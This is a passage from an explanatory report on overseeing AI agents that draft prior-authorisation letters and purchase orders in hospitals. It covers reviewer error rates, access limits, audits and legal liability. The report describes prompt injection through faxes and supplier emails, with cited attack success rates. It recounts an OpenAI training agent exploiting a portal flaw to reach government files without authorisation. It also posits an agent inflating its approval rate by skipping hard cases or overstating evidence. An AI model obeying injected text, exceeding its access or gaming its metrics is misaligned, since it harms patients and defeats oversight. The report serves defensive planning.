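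Doctors seem to intervene more when they have to sign the text. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted visit notes unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, doctors piloting AI-drafted replies in live record systems used few of them and nearly always had to edit those they did use.

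An edited draft can still be wrong, because a doctor might improve the tone and leave a false dose in place. But *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* provides some encouraging evidence for payer letters. Clinicians whose notes needed more complex reasoning and faced more billing and legal scrutiny reported putting more effort into correcting errors.

People can oversee an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting helps a programmer who watches the agent work, but it is much less useful to an authorisation specialist, who usually sees the letter only after the agent has finished.

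### The time that review takes

If an agent drafts 100 letters a day and each takes 7 minutes to review, the hospital needs

$$100 \times 7 = 700 \text{ minutes}$$

of review, or nearly 12 hours. One specialist on an eight-hour shift would have 4.8 minutes per letter, with no breaks and no other work. Realistically the job needs two people. Writing the same letters by hand at 25 minutes each would take about 42 hours, so the hospital still saves a lot of time if these estimates are right.

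Measured review times vary with the document. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 5.1 minutes to review an AI-drafted leaflet and 18.5 minutes to rewrite one themselves.

Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, found no such saving. They randomly assigned eye doctors in Kyoto either to edit AI drafts or to write the documents themselves, and 17 completed the trial. Editing took about a minute less for discharge summaries but nearly a minute more for referral letters, and neither difference was statistically significant. The doctors who wrote their own referral letters had templates and could copy from the record, so each letter took only about three minutes. A hospital with good templates for its common requests may also save little time by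 using AI drafts.

In a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient-portal conversations, AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that medical practices don't budget for these hours. In October 2026, TechTarget's *AI fills front office staffing gaps, but who manages the AI?* reported a survey of 200 executives at US practices with at least 50 medical professionals. Of the executives, 59% called the continuing need for human backup a challenge with front-office AI, and only 7% said their practices were fully staffed and stable. Third Way Health, which sells AI agents and staff to run front offices, commissioned the survey from Wakefield Research.

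The survey covers work such as answering calls and booking appointments, and the published results don't include how much anyone budgets for review. Frederik Mueller, Third Way's chief executive, claims that practices "don't have enough staff budgeted to review AI". He may well be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because his company includes that oversight in its service. The article's main example, Astrana Health, is both a customer and a part-owner of Third Way.

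### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers are more likely to defer to a system when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Linking each claim in a letter to its source should therefore help them catch errors.

Sources can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI tool's answer and its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The tool helped them correct 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

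The important cases are those in which the doctor was right at first and the tool was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases when none of the citations seemed to support the tool's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and no group saw the tool's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm the citations caused. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, regardless of their citations.

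The tool's sources were textbooks, guidelines and case reports, which a doctor has to interpret. A prescription record is more direct evidence of a dose. But suppose the letter says that methotrexate failed and links to a note that the patient stopped taking it. The note looks like proof unless the reviewer reads the next line, which says she stopped because she was planning a pregnancy. The screen should therefore show the linked passage with the text around it.

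Explanations of how the model reached its answer are less promising. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

The reviewer also needs to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, people had to approve actions from prompts with too little information, typically a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends making it clearer what an action will lead to and whether it can be undone. A reviewer is much more likely to catch the mistake in the glove order if the request shows "4,000 boxes, enough for 100 days, ten times the last order" instead of just "400 cases".

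A warning on doubtful cases may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy in tests, plus a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but because it saw both cues together, the trial doesn't show which one worked. A green light on a wrong letter could also do harm, much as a misleading citation can.

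No reviewer in these experiments was asked to confirm particular facts, but there is a good argument for asking. A reviewer can tick a box marked "I have reviewed this letter" in a second, but has to open the note to enter when and why the patient stopped hydroxychloroquine. The software should hide the draft's answer until the reviewer has entered one, or people will copy it. Looking up facts takes time, so the hospital should ask only about those that decide the request, such as the dates of the two older drugs and the tuberculosis test.

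### Second reviewers, test errors and limits

The patient-message simulation gives a rough idea of what a second reviewer would add. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the chance that two doctors chosen at random both miss it is

$$\frac{13}{20} \times \frac{12}{19} \approx 0.41$$

Two separate readings would then catch about 59% of such errors, compared with 35% for one. The gain would be smaller if the second reviewer saw the first one's signature and read less carefully. A second reading also doubles the reviewing work, so it makes sense mainly for expensive drugs, final appeals and large orders.

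Software could do some of the second readings. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), doctors found errors in 57 of 100 AI-drafted messages, while two versions of an automated checker flagged 43 and 36. The doctors found more problems with clinical reasoning, and the checkers flagged more problems with wording. A hospital could use such a checker to point reviewers to particular sentences, but a person would still need to read the letters that pass.

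To know how many errors its reviewers catch, a hospital has to test them, and it can do this by planting errors, as both Anthropic and Biro and colleagues did. It needs to plant a fair number, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average could easily catch anywhere from 8 to 16 out of 20. The software must also restore the correct version before anything goes to a payer or supplier. Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw, so the dangerous commands never ran, even when a tester approved them.

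Anthropic's figures also support a limit on how many requests one person reviews at a stretch, though testers who saw more than 50 may have differed from the rest in other ways. The right limit for letters is unknown, since a letter takes far longer to check than a command. At 7 minutes each, 40 letters take 4 hours and 40 minutes. Fewer requests don't guarantee better review, though. The people in Yan's study who set their own rules saw about 11 requests instead of 18, and still approved more of the unrequested actions.

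A reviewer who never rejects a request deserves a closer look, but may not be at fault. If 5% of requests contain errors and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, the reviewer has only about a 5% chance of approving 100 requests in a row. If the agent improves and only 1% of requests contain errors, the same reviewer's chance rises to more than half. Hospitals can plant errors in requests to tell a careless reviewer from one who had nothing to reject. A quota of rejections would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good requests.

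### Errors in work done by people alone

People make mistakes without AI too. For example, doctors' notes in the intensive care unit that Grattan and colleagues studied were full of copied errors. A hospital should therefore compare an agent and its reviewer with the staff who do the work now, not with perfection.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI drafts are better than human ones. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, from a Dutch hospital, two reviewers both trusted 95.5% of 292 letters by doctors and 85.3% of the AI-written ones. Both rejected nine of the AI letters and none of the doctors'. These figures measure trust rather than errors.

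Takayama and colleagues support the reply better, because they also scored documents that doctors had edited. Specialists rated referral letters out of 10 without knowing how each had been produced. AI drafts that doctors had edited averaged 8.0, letters by doctors alone 6.8, and unedited AI drafts 5.3. Only eight doctors edited the drafts, and a single specialist rated each document, but the result suggests that a person and a model together can do better than either alone.

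Human review can remove many errors in the right conditions. *For the record* cites research on speech-recognition notes in which review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are probably easier to spot than a fluent sentence with the wrong dates, so reviewers of an agent's letters may not do as well.

All these baselines come from clinical documents, not from prior-authorisation requests or requisitions. A hospital can measure its own by having someone check a sample of recent requests that clerks wrote. If $h$ is the clerks' error rate, $p$ the agent's and $d$ the share of the agent's errors that reviewers catch, then the agent and reviewer together send out fewer errors when

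$$p(1-d) < h$$

Suppose the agent makes errors in 5% of letters and reviewers catch a third of them, as the doctors did with patient messages. About 3.3% of letters would still go out with an error. That is lower than the clerks' error rate if theirs is 5%, but more than three times as high if theirs is 1%. To match clerks at 1%, the reviewers would have to catch 80% of the agent's errors.

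## What the agent may read and do

Reviewers will miss some errors, so a hospital also has to limit the harm an agent can do. If an agent can open only one patient's chart, for example, it can't expose anyone else's records. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, warns that AI systems can give attackers new routes through excessive access, untrusted inputs or automated actions without safeguards. An office agent could easily have all three weaknesses, because it searches charts, reads faxes from strangers and submits forms.

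### How the agent gets in

An agent needs an account, which determines what it can open, and a way to operate the software. The account can be its own or a staff member's. The agent can operate the software by exchanging data directly through an API or by controlling the screen. The hospital makes these two choices separately, so an agent with its own account might still click through web pages.

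| Access | What it allows | What it hides or risks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Permissions that fit the task, and a way to shut out the agent without affecting staff | Which person asked for the work, unless the software also records that |
| A staff member's login | Everything that person can open | Whether the person or the agent took an action |
| An API | Access to particular fields instead of whole pages | The agent's work, since there is no screen to watch |
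| Control of the screen | Work in portals that have no API | Little from the agent, which may also see other patients' names on the page |

The agent should have its own identity, linked to the person or system it is working for. Lending it a clerk's login is the quickest option but the worst, because the EHR would record the agent's actions as the clerk's. If the agent opened 300 charts overnight, the record would show that the clerk had opened them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, says that sharing logins with agents has quickly become common and calls it a bad idea in all contexts. It singles out health information and financial transactions, where an organisation may later have to prove who did what.

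API keys carry a similar risk. A key works like a password for software, so anyone who copies it can use it. NIST warns that developers often leave long-lived keys in configuration files and logs. A safer credential for the letter agent would work for only one patient's chart and expire after an hour. A thief could still misuse it during that hour.

The hospital doesn't control accounts on a payer's portal, so it should ask the payer for a separate account for the agent. If the payer refuses, a member of staff can log in and submit the agent's draft. This saves less time but keeps the record accurate.

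NIST has not yet published a standard design for a hospital to copy. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project to build and document a working example. The draft consists mostly of questions, such as how to link an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

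By mid-November the NCCoE had added a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments and listed no practice guide. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) Hospitals can already use older standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets one program give another limited access without sharing a password.

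Companies that answered a separate NIST request about securing agents broadly agreed that each agent should have a unique identity, narrow permissions and access that can be withdrawn quickly, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Some of them, such as Okta, sell identity software, so they have a commercial interest in that answer.

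### The minimum necessary

The main security principle is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its task requires. In the US, the HIPAA Privacy Rule similarly requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information it uses or discloses to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This requirement does not cover information sent to another clinician for treatment, so the rheumatologist may send a colleague the whole chart. It does cover payment, which includes prior authorisation, so the letter agent may send the payer only what the request needs.

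A hospital may generally rely on a payer's statement of what information the payer needs, as long as that reliance is reasonable. The rule also requires hospitals to identify which staff need which information for their jobs, and an agent can be treated as one more role.

Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose actions aren't fully predictable. This is difficult for a general assistant, but the steps of a prior-authorisation request or a purchase requisition are mostly known in advance, so the hospital can allow those steps and refuse everything else.

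| | Letter agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| May read | The current patient's diagnoses, medications, test results, relevant notes and insurance details, and the payer's policy | Item master, stock counts, contracts, budgets, open orders and suppliers' messages |
| May write without approval | Draft letters and forms, and the payer's decision in the EHR | Requisitions, and orders within a pre-approved amount |
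| May do after approval | Submit requests and send records to the patient's payer | Issue or change other orders |
| No access | Other patients' charts, therapists' private notes, treatment orders and its own permissions | Patient charts, delivery records, payments, suppliers' bank details and its own spending limits |

The purchasing agent seldom needs information about patients. To requisition a hip implant that a surgeon has already used, it needs the product code, the price and a case number that staff can trace. The EHR can supply these without giving the agent access to the chart.

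Access can also be too narrow. Suppose a scanned letter about the arthritis patient's hydroxychloroquine is filed under dermatology, and the letter agent can't open dermatology records. If its search returns nothing, the agent will treat the drug as unrecorded and may send staff to ask another clinic for a letter the hospital already has. The EHR should flag when search results are restricted, so that the agent can ask an authorisation specialist to check them. The specialist can release that one letter without giving the agent access to the rest of the department's notes.

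### Instructions written by outsiders

Much of what these agents read comes from outside the hospital, including referral notes and faxes from other clinics, text on payers' portals, and quotes and emails from suppliers. A language model receives this text together with the hospital's instructions and has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart. Prompt injection is text in a document or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

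A malicious fax could lead the letter agent to send records to the wrong place, and a supplier's quote could lead the purchasing agent to favour that supplier. Harmless text can also cause mistakes. If a payer's portal displays a general notice asking for "complete medical records", the letter agent might attach the whole chart when two clinic notes would be enough.

The agent has to follow payers' requirements, so it can't ignore every instruction in outside documents. Text in those documents should be allowed to supply facts and list required documents, but never to change the recipient, the spending limit or what the agent can open. Other software has to enforce these limits, because the text might mislead the model.

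In August 2025, Anthropic reported testing its browser agent on 123 cases of prompt injection. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. Anthropic ran both tests itself and used different attacks in each, so the fall from 11.2% to 1% isn't a precise measure of progress. Neither test used hospital documents.

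A success rate of 1% is less reassuring for an agent that reads thousands of documents. If each hostile document independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Most hospitals would probably receive far fewer hostile documents than that, but an attacker can keep sending them at almost no cost.

One precaution is to split the work between two models. The first reads the fax and fills in fixed fields, such as the drug, dose and dates, but has no tools. The second can use tools but receives only those fields, so an instruction hidden in the fax is much less likely to reach it. A false dose would still get through because it fits the field, so someone has to check the facts against their source.

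### False changes to bank details

Criminals were stealing supplier payments by sending false changes of bank details long before AI agents existed. Some take over the supplier's real email account, so even the sender's address looks right.

The losses can grow before anyone notices. If the hospital buys $2,400 of gloves every ten days and the supplier takes 60 days to query the missing money, the criminal receives six payments, or $14,400. Matching the invoices wouldn't catch the fraud, and neither would checking the supplier or the payment size, because the supplier is on the approved list and no payment is unusually large.

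An agent makes this fraud easier in some ways. It can process a change within seconds of receiving the email, whereas a busy clerk might leave it until the afternoon and hear from the real supplier first. A clerk who has dealt with the supplier for years might also notice that the message sounds wrong. With an agent, the criminal can write text aimed at it as well as at staff.

The agent could also make a false request look more trustworthy. If it copies the new account number from the email into an internal form, the finance employee sees a request that seems to come from the hospital's own system. The form should therefore show the original message, the sender's full address and a warning that nobody has confirmed the change.

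An agent without access to suppliers' bank details can't change them itself, but it can still persuade a person to do so, so finance staff still need to confirm every change with the supplier by phone. Ordinary software can help by delaying the first payment to any new account and alerting the supplier through its old contact details. If a criminal controls the supplier's email, an alert sent there is useless, but the phone call should still work.

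### The Medicare portal incident

An agent can exceed its task without any hostile text or stolen login. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. This happened during OpenAI's own model training, not in a hospital deployment. The training included questions about health and public spending in Australia, and the portal held aggregated statistics, not patient records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

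Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it turned to the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time. It found a weakness there that let it send instructions to the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or login details.

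OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the incident. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next afternoon. The government disclosed the incident later that month. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

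In November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review, including that AI companies be required to report such incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

A hospital's agent would have narrower tasks and, one hopes, stronger safeguards, so we can infer little from the incident about how often this might happen there. But it shows why permissions on the agent's own account aren't enough. The agent had no permission to open those files, but a flaw in the portal let it in. NIST also notes that agents with tightly limited access may still exploit a weakness or find a forgotten login.

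To reduce this risk, the hospital can restrict the agent's network connection to the few systems it needs. If a system refuses a request, such as when a payer's portal denies access to a page, the agent should stop trying and report the problem to staff. Software should pause the agent if it keeps trying other routes.

### Limits outside the model

An instruction such as "never spend more than $5,000" works only if the model follows it. A spending limit set in the ERP still applies when the model misinterprets its instructions or acts on a misleading email from a supplier, provided the agent can't change the limit.

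| Limit | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions in the EHR and ERP | Opening another patient's chart or changing a supplier's bank details | Misuse of information the agent is allowed to read, or a flaw in the software |
| Lists of allowed suppliers and recipients | Sending an order or a chart to a stranger | Sending the wrong order or too many records to an approved recipient |
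| Spending caps | One very large loss | Repeated small losses, or a wrong purchase below the cap |
| Separate read and write accounts | Submission by the account that reads outside documents | A false statement that passes from the draft into the approved request |
| A stop switch | Further actions | Harm the agent has already done, or harm nobody has noticed |

The lists of approved suppliers and payers should specify a bank account for each supplier and a fax number for each payer and type of request. The letter agent should be able to send a patient's records only to that patient's payer, even if other payers are on the list. Someone should be responsible for keeping the lists current, because payers change their fax numbers and the agent could otherwise send a chart to whoever has the old number.

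Spending limits should cover a period as well as a single order. With a limit of $5,000 per order and no daily limit, an agent caught in a loop could place 20 orders of $2,400 and spend $48,000 overnight. A daily limit of $10,000 would stop it after four orders, but it could still waste nearly $30,000 over a three-day holiday weekend if nobody was watching.

Separating the accounts limits the effect of a prompt injection. The account that reads charts and faxes can prepare a request but can't send it. The account that sends requests can open only the approved file, so it can't look through the chart for more records. If the draft contains an unnecessary psychiatric note and the reviewer misses it, the second account will still send it.

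### Stopping the agent and working by hand

A stop switch should cancel the agent's credentials, hold any queued actions and list the requests the agent has left unfinished. If it only closes the agent's window, a scheduled fax could still go out, or staff could resubmit a request without knowing that the payer already has it. More than one person should have authority to use the switch, including someone on duty at night if the agent works then.

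Someone still has to do the work after the agent stops. Suppose an agent drafts 100 letters a day and two specialists review them. Writing a letter by hand takes about 25 minutes, so in two eight-hour shifts the specialists can write

$$\frac{2 \times 480}{25} \approx 38 \text{ letters}$$

The backlog then grows by 62 letters a day and reaches 186 after three days. Once the agent is working again, the specialists can review about 137 letters a day at 7 minutes each. They would need about five more days to clear the backlog, assuming they did nothing else.

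The hospital should decide in advance which requests come first when the agent is unavailable, such as urgent cancer treatment and appeals close to their deadlines. Staff need working portal logins, current templates and a list of deadlines that they can open without the agent. In purchasing, ordinary software can continue to calculate reorder points, and a buyer can place the most urgent orders by hand.

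Staff who only review drafts may forget how to use a payer's portal, and new staff may never learn. A hospital could have all staff complete a few requests by hand each month and occasionally switch the agent off for a day. If the test is planned for a quiet day, staff would find an expired login or a missing phone number while the agent could still be switched back on to help with the backlog.

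## How deployments are audited and who answers for errors

A hospital needs an audit to find out whether the agent's approval gates, permissions and spending limits work as intended. The audit should begin before the agent sends its first letter and continue for as long as the agent is in use. It also produces the evidence the hospital will need if a payer or the government accuses it of making false statements.

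### From a trial run to full use

The safest first stage is a trial in which the agent drafts real letters and requisitions but has no login to send them. Clerks do the same work without seeing the drafts, and someone else compares both versions with the chart. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a legal department that runs a side-by-side pilot before using its contract-reading tool on any new type of clause. A hospital could do the same for each new drug or payer.

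The trial should include the hospital's worst documents as well as its best. In another of COSO's examples, a tool that looked for termination clauses was accurate on clean PDFs but much less so on scanned faxes. Other clinics often send a patient's earlier history by fax, so a trial using only notes typed at the hospital would make the agent look more accurate than it is.

A trial that sends none of the agent's work can't show what payers would decide, because they see only the clerk's letter. It also doesn't test submission, and the two leading agents in HealthAdminBench got no more than about 71% of such final steps right. The hospital can test these steps on a copy of its own ERP, but it probably has no copy of a payer's portal.

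The next stage is a limited release, perhaps with one drug, one payer and a few specialists who approve every submission. Duke released its authorisation tool one drug at a time. For purchasing, the hospital could start with contracted stock such as gloves. It should write down beforehand what would make it expand, pause or withdraw the agent. For example, it might expand after 300 letters if the agent has made no more errors than clerks do and has sent no records to the wrong recipient. Managers who set the standard after seeing the results may choose one that the agent has already met.

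Once an agent is in full use, people can check a sample of requests while software monitors all of them, counting refused submissions, unanswered questions and requests close to their deadlines. COSO recommends combining live figures like these with scheduled in-depth reviews, because a gradual decline in accuracy is hard to notice from day to day.

An audit that checks only the letters the agent sent will miss any it failed to write. COSO describes an accounting system that estimated monthly expenses from past invoices. When one supplier switched to quarterly bills, the system stopped recording that supplier's monthly expense, and staff noticed only when they compared totals at the end of the month. To catch similar omissions, a hospital can check that every infusion booked for next month has an authorisation.

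### What to store for each action

A payer may ask, eight months after approving abatacept, for the clinic note showing that hydroxychloroquine failed. If nobody can find it, the agent may have invented the failure, misread a real note or cited a note that someone later changed. The hospital can tell which of these happened only if it kept the right records.

Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum set of seven items to store for every action with effects outside the system. The examples below apply their list to prior-authorisation letters and purchase requisitions.

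| Item | Prior-authorisation letter | Glove order |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | The agent's account, and the specialist it was working for | The agent's account, the requester and the spending limit |
| Rule applied, and the outcome | Versions of the payer's policy and the hospital's approval rule | Monthly allowance checked, order within it |
| State before the action | The notes and test results the agent read, with their dates | Stock count, contract price and remaining budget |
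| Exact action proposed | Final letter, form, attachments and recipient | 40 cases at $60, with the supplier and delivery address |
| Approval or exception | Who approved the letter, when, and with what edits | The budget holder's approval, given in advance or for this order |
| Outside reference | The payer's reference number | The purchase-order number |
| Link to the full record | An identifier that connects all the steps | The same |

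The purchasing agent in Koch and Wellbrock's example waited for approval but didn't record who gave it or the state of the order and budget at the time. The purchase may be reasonable, but nobody can prove that the right person approved it.

Suppose a glove supplier later charges $62 a case instead of the contract price of $60. If the log entry is only "approved, 14:02", the hospital can't tell which price the budget holder saw when approving the order, or check whether that person had authority to approve it.

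COSO's list of what to record includes the model's version, which Koch and Wellbrock's list omits, along with its instructions, settings, outputs and any added tools. The hospital should also keep the agent's first draft, because comparing it with the final letter shows what the reviewer corrected. The same record should include the payer's decision, so that auditors can look for patterns in denials.

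If someone can amend a note after the agent reads it, the hospital should store the version the agent read, not just a link to the chart. A hash of that version is enough if the EHR keeps old versions. Stored copies contain patient information and need the same protection as the chart. The agent shouldn't be able to change or delete its own log.

A log can record what happened without proving that the software would have stopped a forbidden action, as Sure (2026) points out in *CAGE-1*, a technical report on evaluating companies' agents. Sure proposes replaying an action under changed conditions. For example, an auditor could load a past glove order into a test copy of the ERP, remove the budget holder's authority and check whether the software refuses the order.

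Rerunning the language model is less useful because it may write a different letter the second time, which is another reason to keep the original draft. Koch and Wellbrock expect complete records to make disputes cheaper to resolve, but leave testing this to later research.

### How many letters to check

Auditors can't reread every letter, and a clean sample proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random letters is $(1-p)^{300}$. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, we solve

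$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01$$

Finding no errors in a sample of 300 letters is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1%, or 100 faulty letters in 10,000. Finding none in 600 would lower that limit to about 0.5%.

If auditors find errors in five of 300 letters, the best estimate of the agent's error rate is 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 3.9%. In 10,000 letters, that is about 50 to 390 with errors. If clerks make errors in 2% of their letters, this sample can't show whether the agent is better or worse.

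The evidence for any one payer is weaker still. If the 300 letters are spread evenly across six payers, each has only 50, and finding no errors in 50 letters is consistent with an error rate of almost 6%. An agent could handle five payers' portals well and still make regular mistakes on the sixth.

These figures assume that the auditors find every error in the letters they read. If they find only 60%, finding five errors means there are probably about eight, an error rate of 2.8%. Auditors should therefore check each letter against the patient's chart and have more time per letter than the original reviewers had. The hospital can also plant errors to test the auditors.

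The hospital should check a larger share of expensive requests, because each mistake costs more. It should also check more of the letters that reviewers approved without edits, because some may have gone out unread. Within each group, software should choose the letters at random so that neither the reviewers nor the vendor can influence the choice.

In this fictional example, auditors check 100 letters from each of three groups:

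| Group | Letters in a year | Errors in 100 checked | Estimated errors in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatments | 1,000 | 6 | 60 |
| Other letters, unedited | 2,000 | 4 | 80 |
| Other letters, edited | 7,000 | 1 | 70 |
| Total | 10,000 | 11 in 300 | 210 |

The auditors found errors in 3.7% of the letters they checked, but the estimated rate for the year is 2.1%, because they deliberately checked more of the risky letters. Reporting 3.7% would overstate the agent's error rate, while a sample of mostly low-cost, edited letters would understate it.

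Two reviews of the same organisation's diagnosis codes can find very different error rates. The Villages Health System, a Florida medical group, reviewed codes it had submitted for 2023. According to Mondaq's *The Villages Health System Settles Medicare Advantage Risk-Adjustment Allegations For $541.5 Million* (2026), the group's own coders checked certain high-risk codes and found about 54% unsupported by the records. An outside consultant separately reviewed codes added after the visits and found 23% unsupported. Neither rate would be a fair estimate for all the group's codes.

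### Measures that mislead

An agent can raise its approval rate, an obvious measure of success, by avoiding difficult cases. Suppose clerks submit 100 requests and payers approve 80. Given the same 100 cases, an agent leaves the hardest 20 unfinished, submits the other 80 and gets 72 approvals. Its approval rate is 90%, compared with 80% for the clerks, but eight fewer patients have an approval. An agent could also raise its rate by overstating the evidence, at least until a payer asks for the records.

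Time saved is a misleading measure if the hospital counts only the time spent on the letter. Reviewing a draft in 7 minutes instead of writing a letter in 25 saves 18 minutes. But if the agent's letters lead to ten extra denials per hundred, and each denial takes two hours to appeal, the appeals use up an average of 12 of those 18 minutes per letter. The apparent saving also grows when reviewers stop reading carefully.

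In purchasing, the hospital should review spending alongside shortages and rush deliveries. For letters, it should report the approval rate alongside the share of requests submitted and the error rate from the audit sample. COSO suggests setting an acceptable range for several measures at once. For example, a hospital might accept minor errors in 2% of letters but investigate every case in which records went to the wrong recipient.

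### Reviews after a change or an incident

A trial's results apply only to the model, payer policy and portal that it tested. COSO advises organisations to reassess the risks of any significant change, including one made by a vendor, before it affects their work. When the model changes, the hospital can run both the old and new models on a saved set of past requests with known correct answers, including some with missing documents.

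Suppose a hospital tests the old and new versions of an agent on 200 prior-authorisation requests. Both versions are right on 180 and wrong on 4, only the old version is right on 12, and only the new version is right on 4. Accuracy has fallen from 96% to 92%. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would still happen about 8% of the time, so the test doesn't prove that the new version is worse. The result is still a good reason to delay the update and read the 12 letters that only the new version got wrong.

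When a payer changes its policy, someone must update the correct answers in the test set and recheck any drafts waiting for approval. After a portal changes, a staff member can watch the agent submit one request before releasing the rest of the queue.

COSO's example of the contract tool that struggled with faxes also shows the value of frequent checks. A vendor's update to the text-recognition software later made the tool less accurate. The team discovered the problem through quarterly monitoring and restored the old version within 24 hours. A letter agent that drafts 100 letters each working day could write more than 6,000 between quarterly checks. Rerunning the test set whenever the vendor releases an update would be a much quicker way to find such problems.

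When a complaint reveals an error, the hospital should check whether other letters are affected. If the agent misread the hydroxychloroquine note because of an unusual abbreviation, it may have made the same mistake in every letter based on that clinic's notes. The hospital should pause similar requests and preserve the logs while it searches. It then has to correct the record with each payer and tell the clinicians and any patients whose treatment was affected.

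COSO recommends recording the cause of an error, the correction and the result of a later test. Possible causes include bad data, wrong settings, poorly written instructions, and model changes that bypassed the usual approval. Recording only that "the AI made a mistake" isn't specific enough to show what needs fixing.

### What privacy law requires

Some of this record-keeping is compulsory for an agent that handles patient information. The HIPAA Security Rule (eCFR, *Technical safeguards*) requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient information, so keeping a log that nobody examines does not meet the requirement.

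The rule also requires a unique name or number for tracking each user, and it limits access to people "or software programs" with access rights. It doesn't explicitly require a separate number for each program, but letting the agent use a clerk's login would defeat the purpose of tracking users.

The same duties apply to business associates, the outside companies that handle patient information for a hospital. An agent's vendor will usually be one, so both the vendor and the hospital must keep the system secure. But these technical requirements don't mention storing drafts, model versions or the reasons for an approval, so a hospital could comply with them and still be unable to explain a false sentence in a letter. They also don't cover a purchasing agent that never handles patient information.

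### False statements to public payers

The False Claims Act, the main US federal law against defrauding the government, could make an agent's errors very expensive. Under the U.S. Code (2010), a person is liable for knowingly presenting a false claim, causing someone else to present one, or making a false statement that is material to one. The Act can also cover claims sent to a private company, such as an insurer that runs a Medicare Advantage plan, if the government provides part of the money.

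A prior-authorisation request doesn't ask for payment yet, so it may not by itself be a claim under the False Claims Act. But if it falsely states that an older drug failed, and that helps persuade the payer to cover the treatment, the hospital's later bill could be a false claim. The Act doesn't cover letters to purely private insurers, although other fraud laws and the hospital's contract with the insurer may apply.

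Under the Act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023) explains that all three depend on what the defendant thought and believed. Deliberate ignorance means being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding checking it. Reckless disregard means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and submitting it anyway.

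On that reading, a specialist who checks a letter carefully but misses a wrong date probably hasn't acted knowingly. A manager who learns from an audit that one letter in twenty contains an unsupported claim, and changes nothing, is much more exposed to liability. The text doesn't mention AI agents, so it is less certain how courts would treat such a case.

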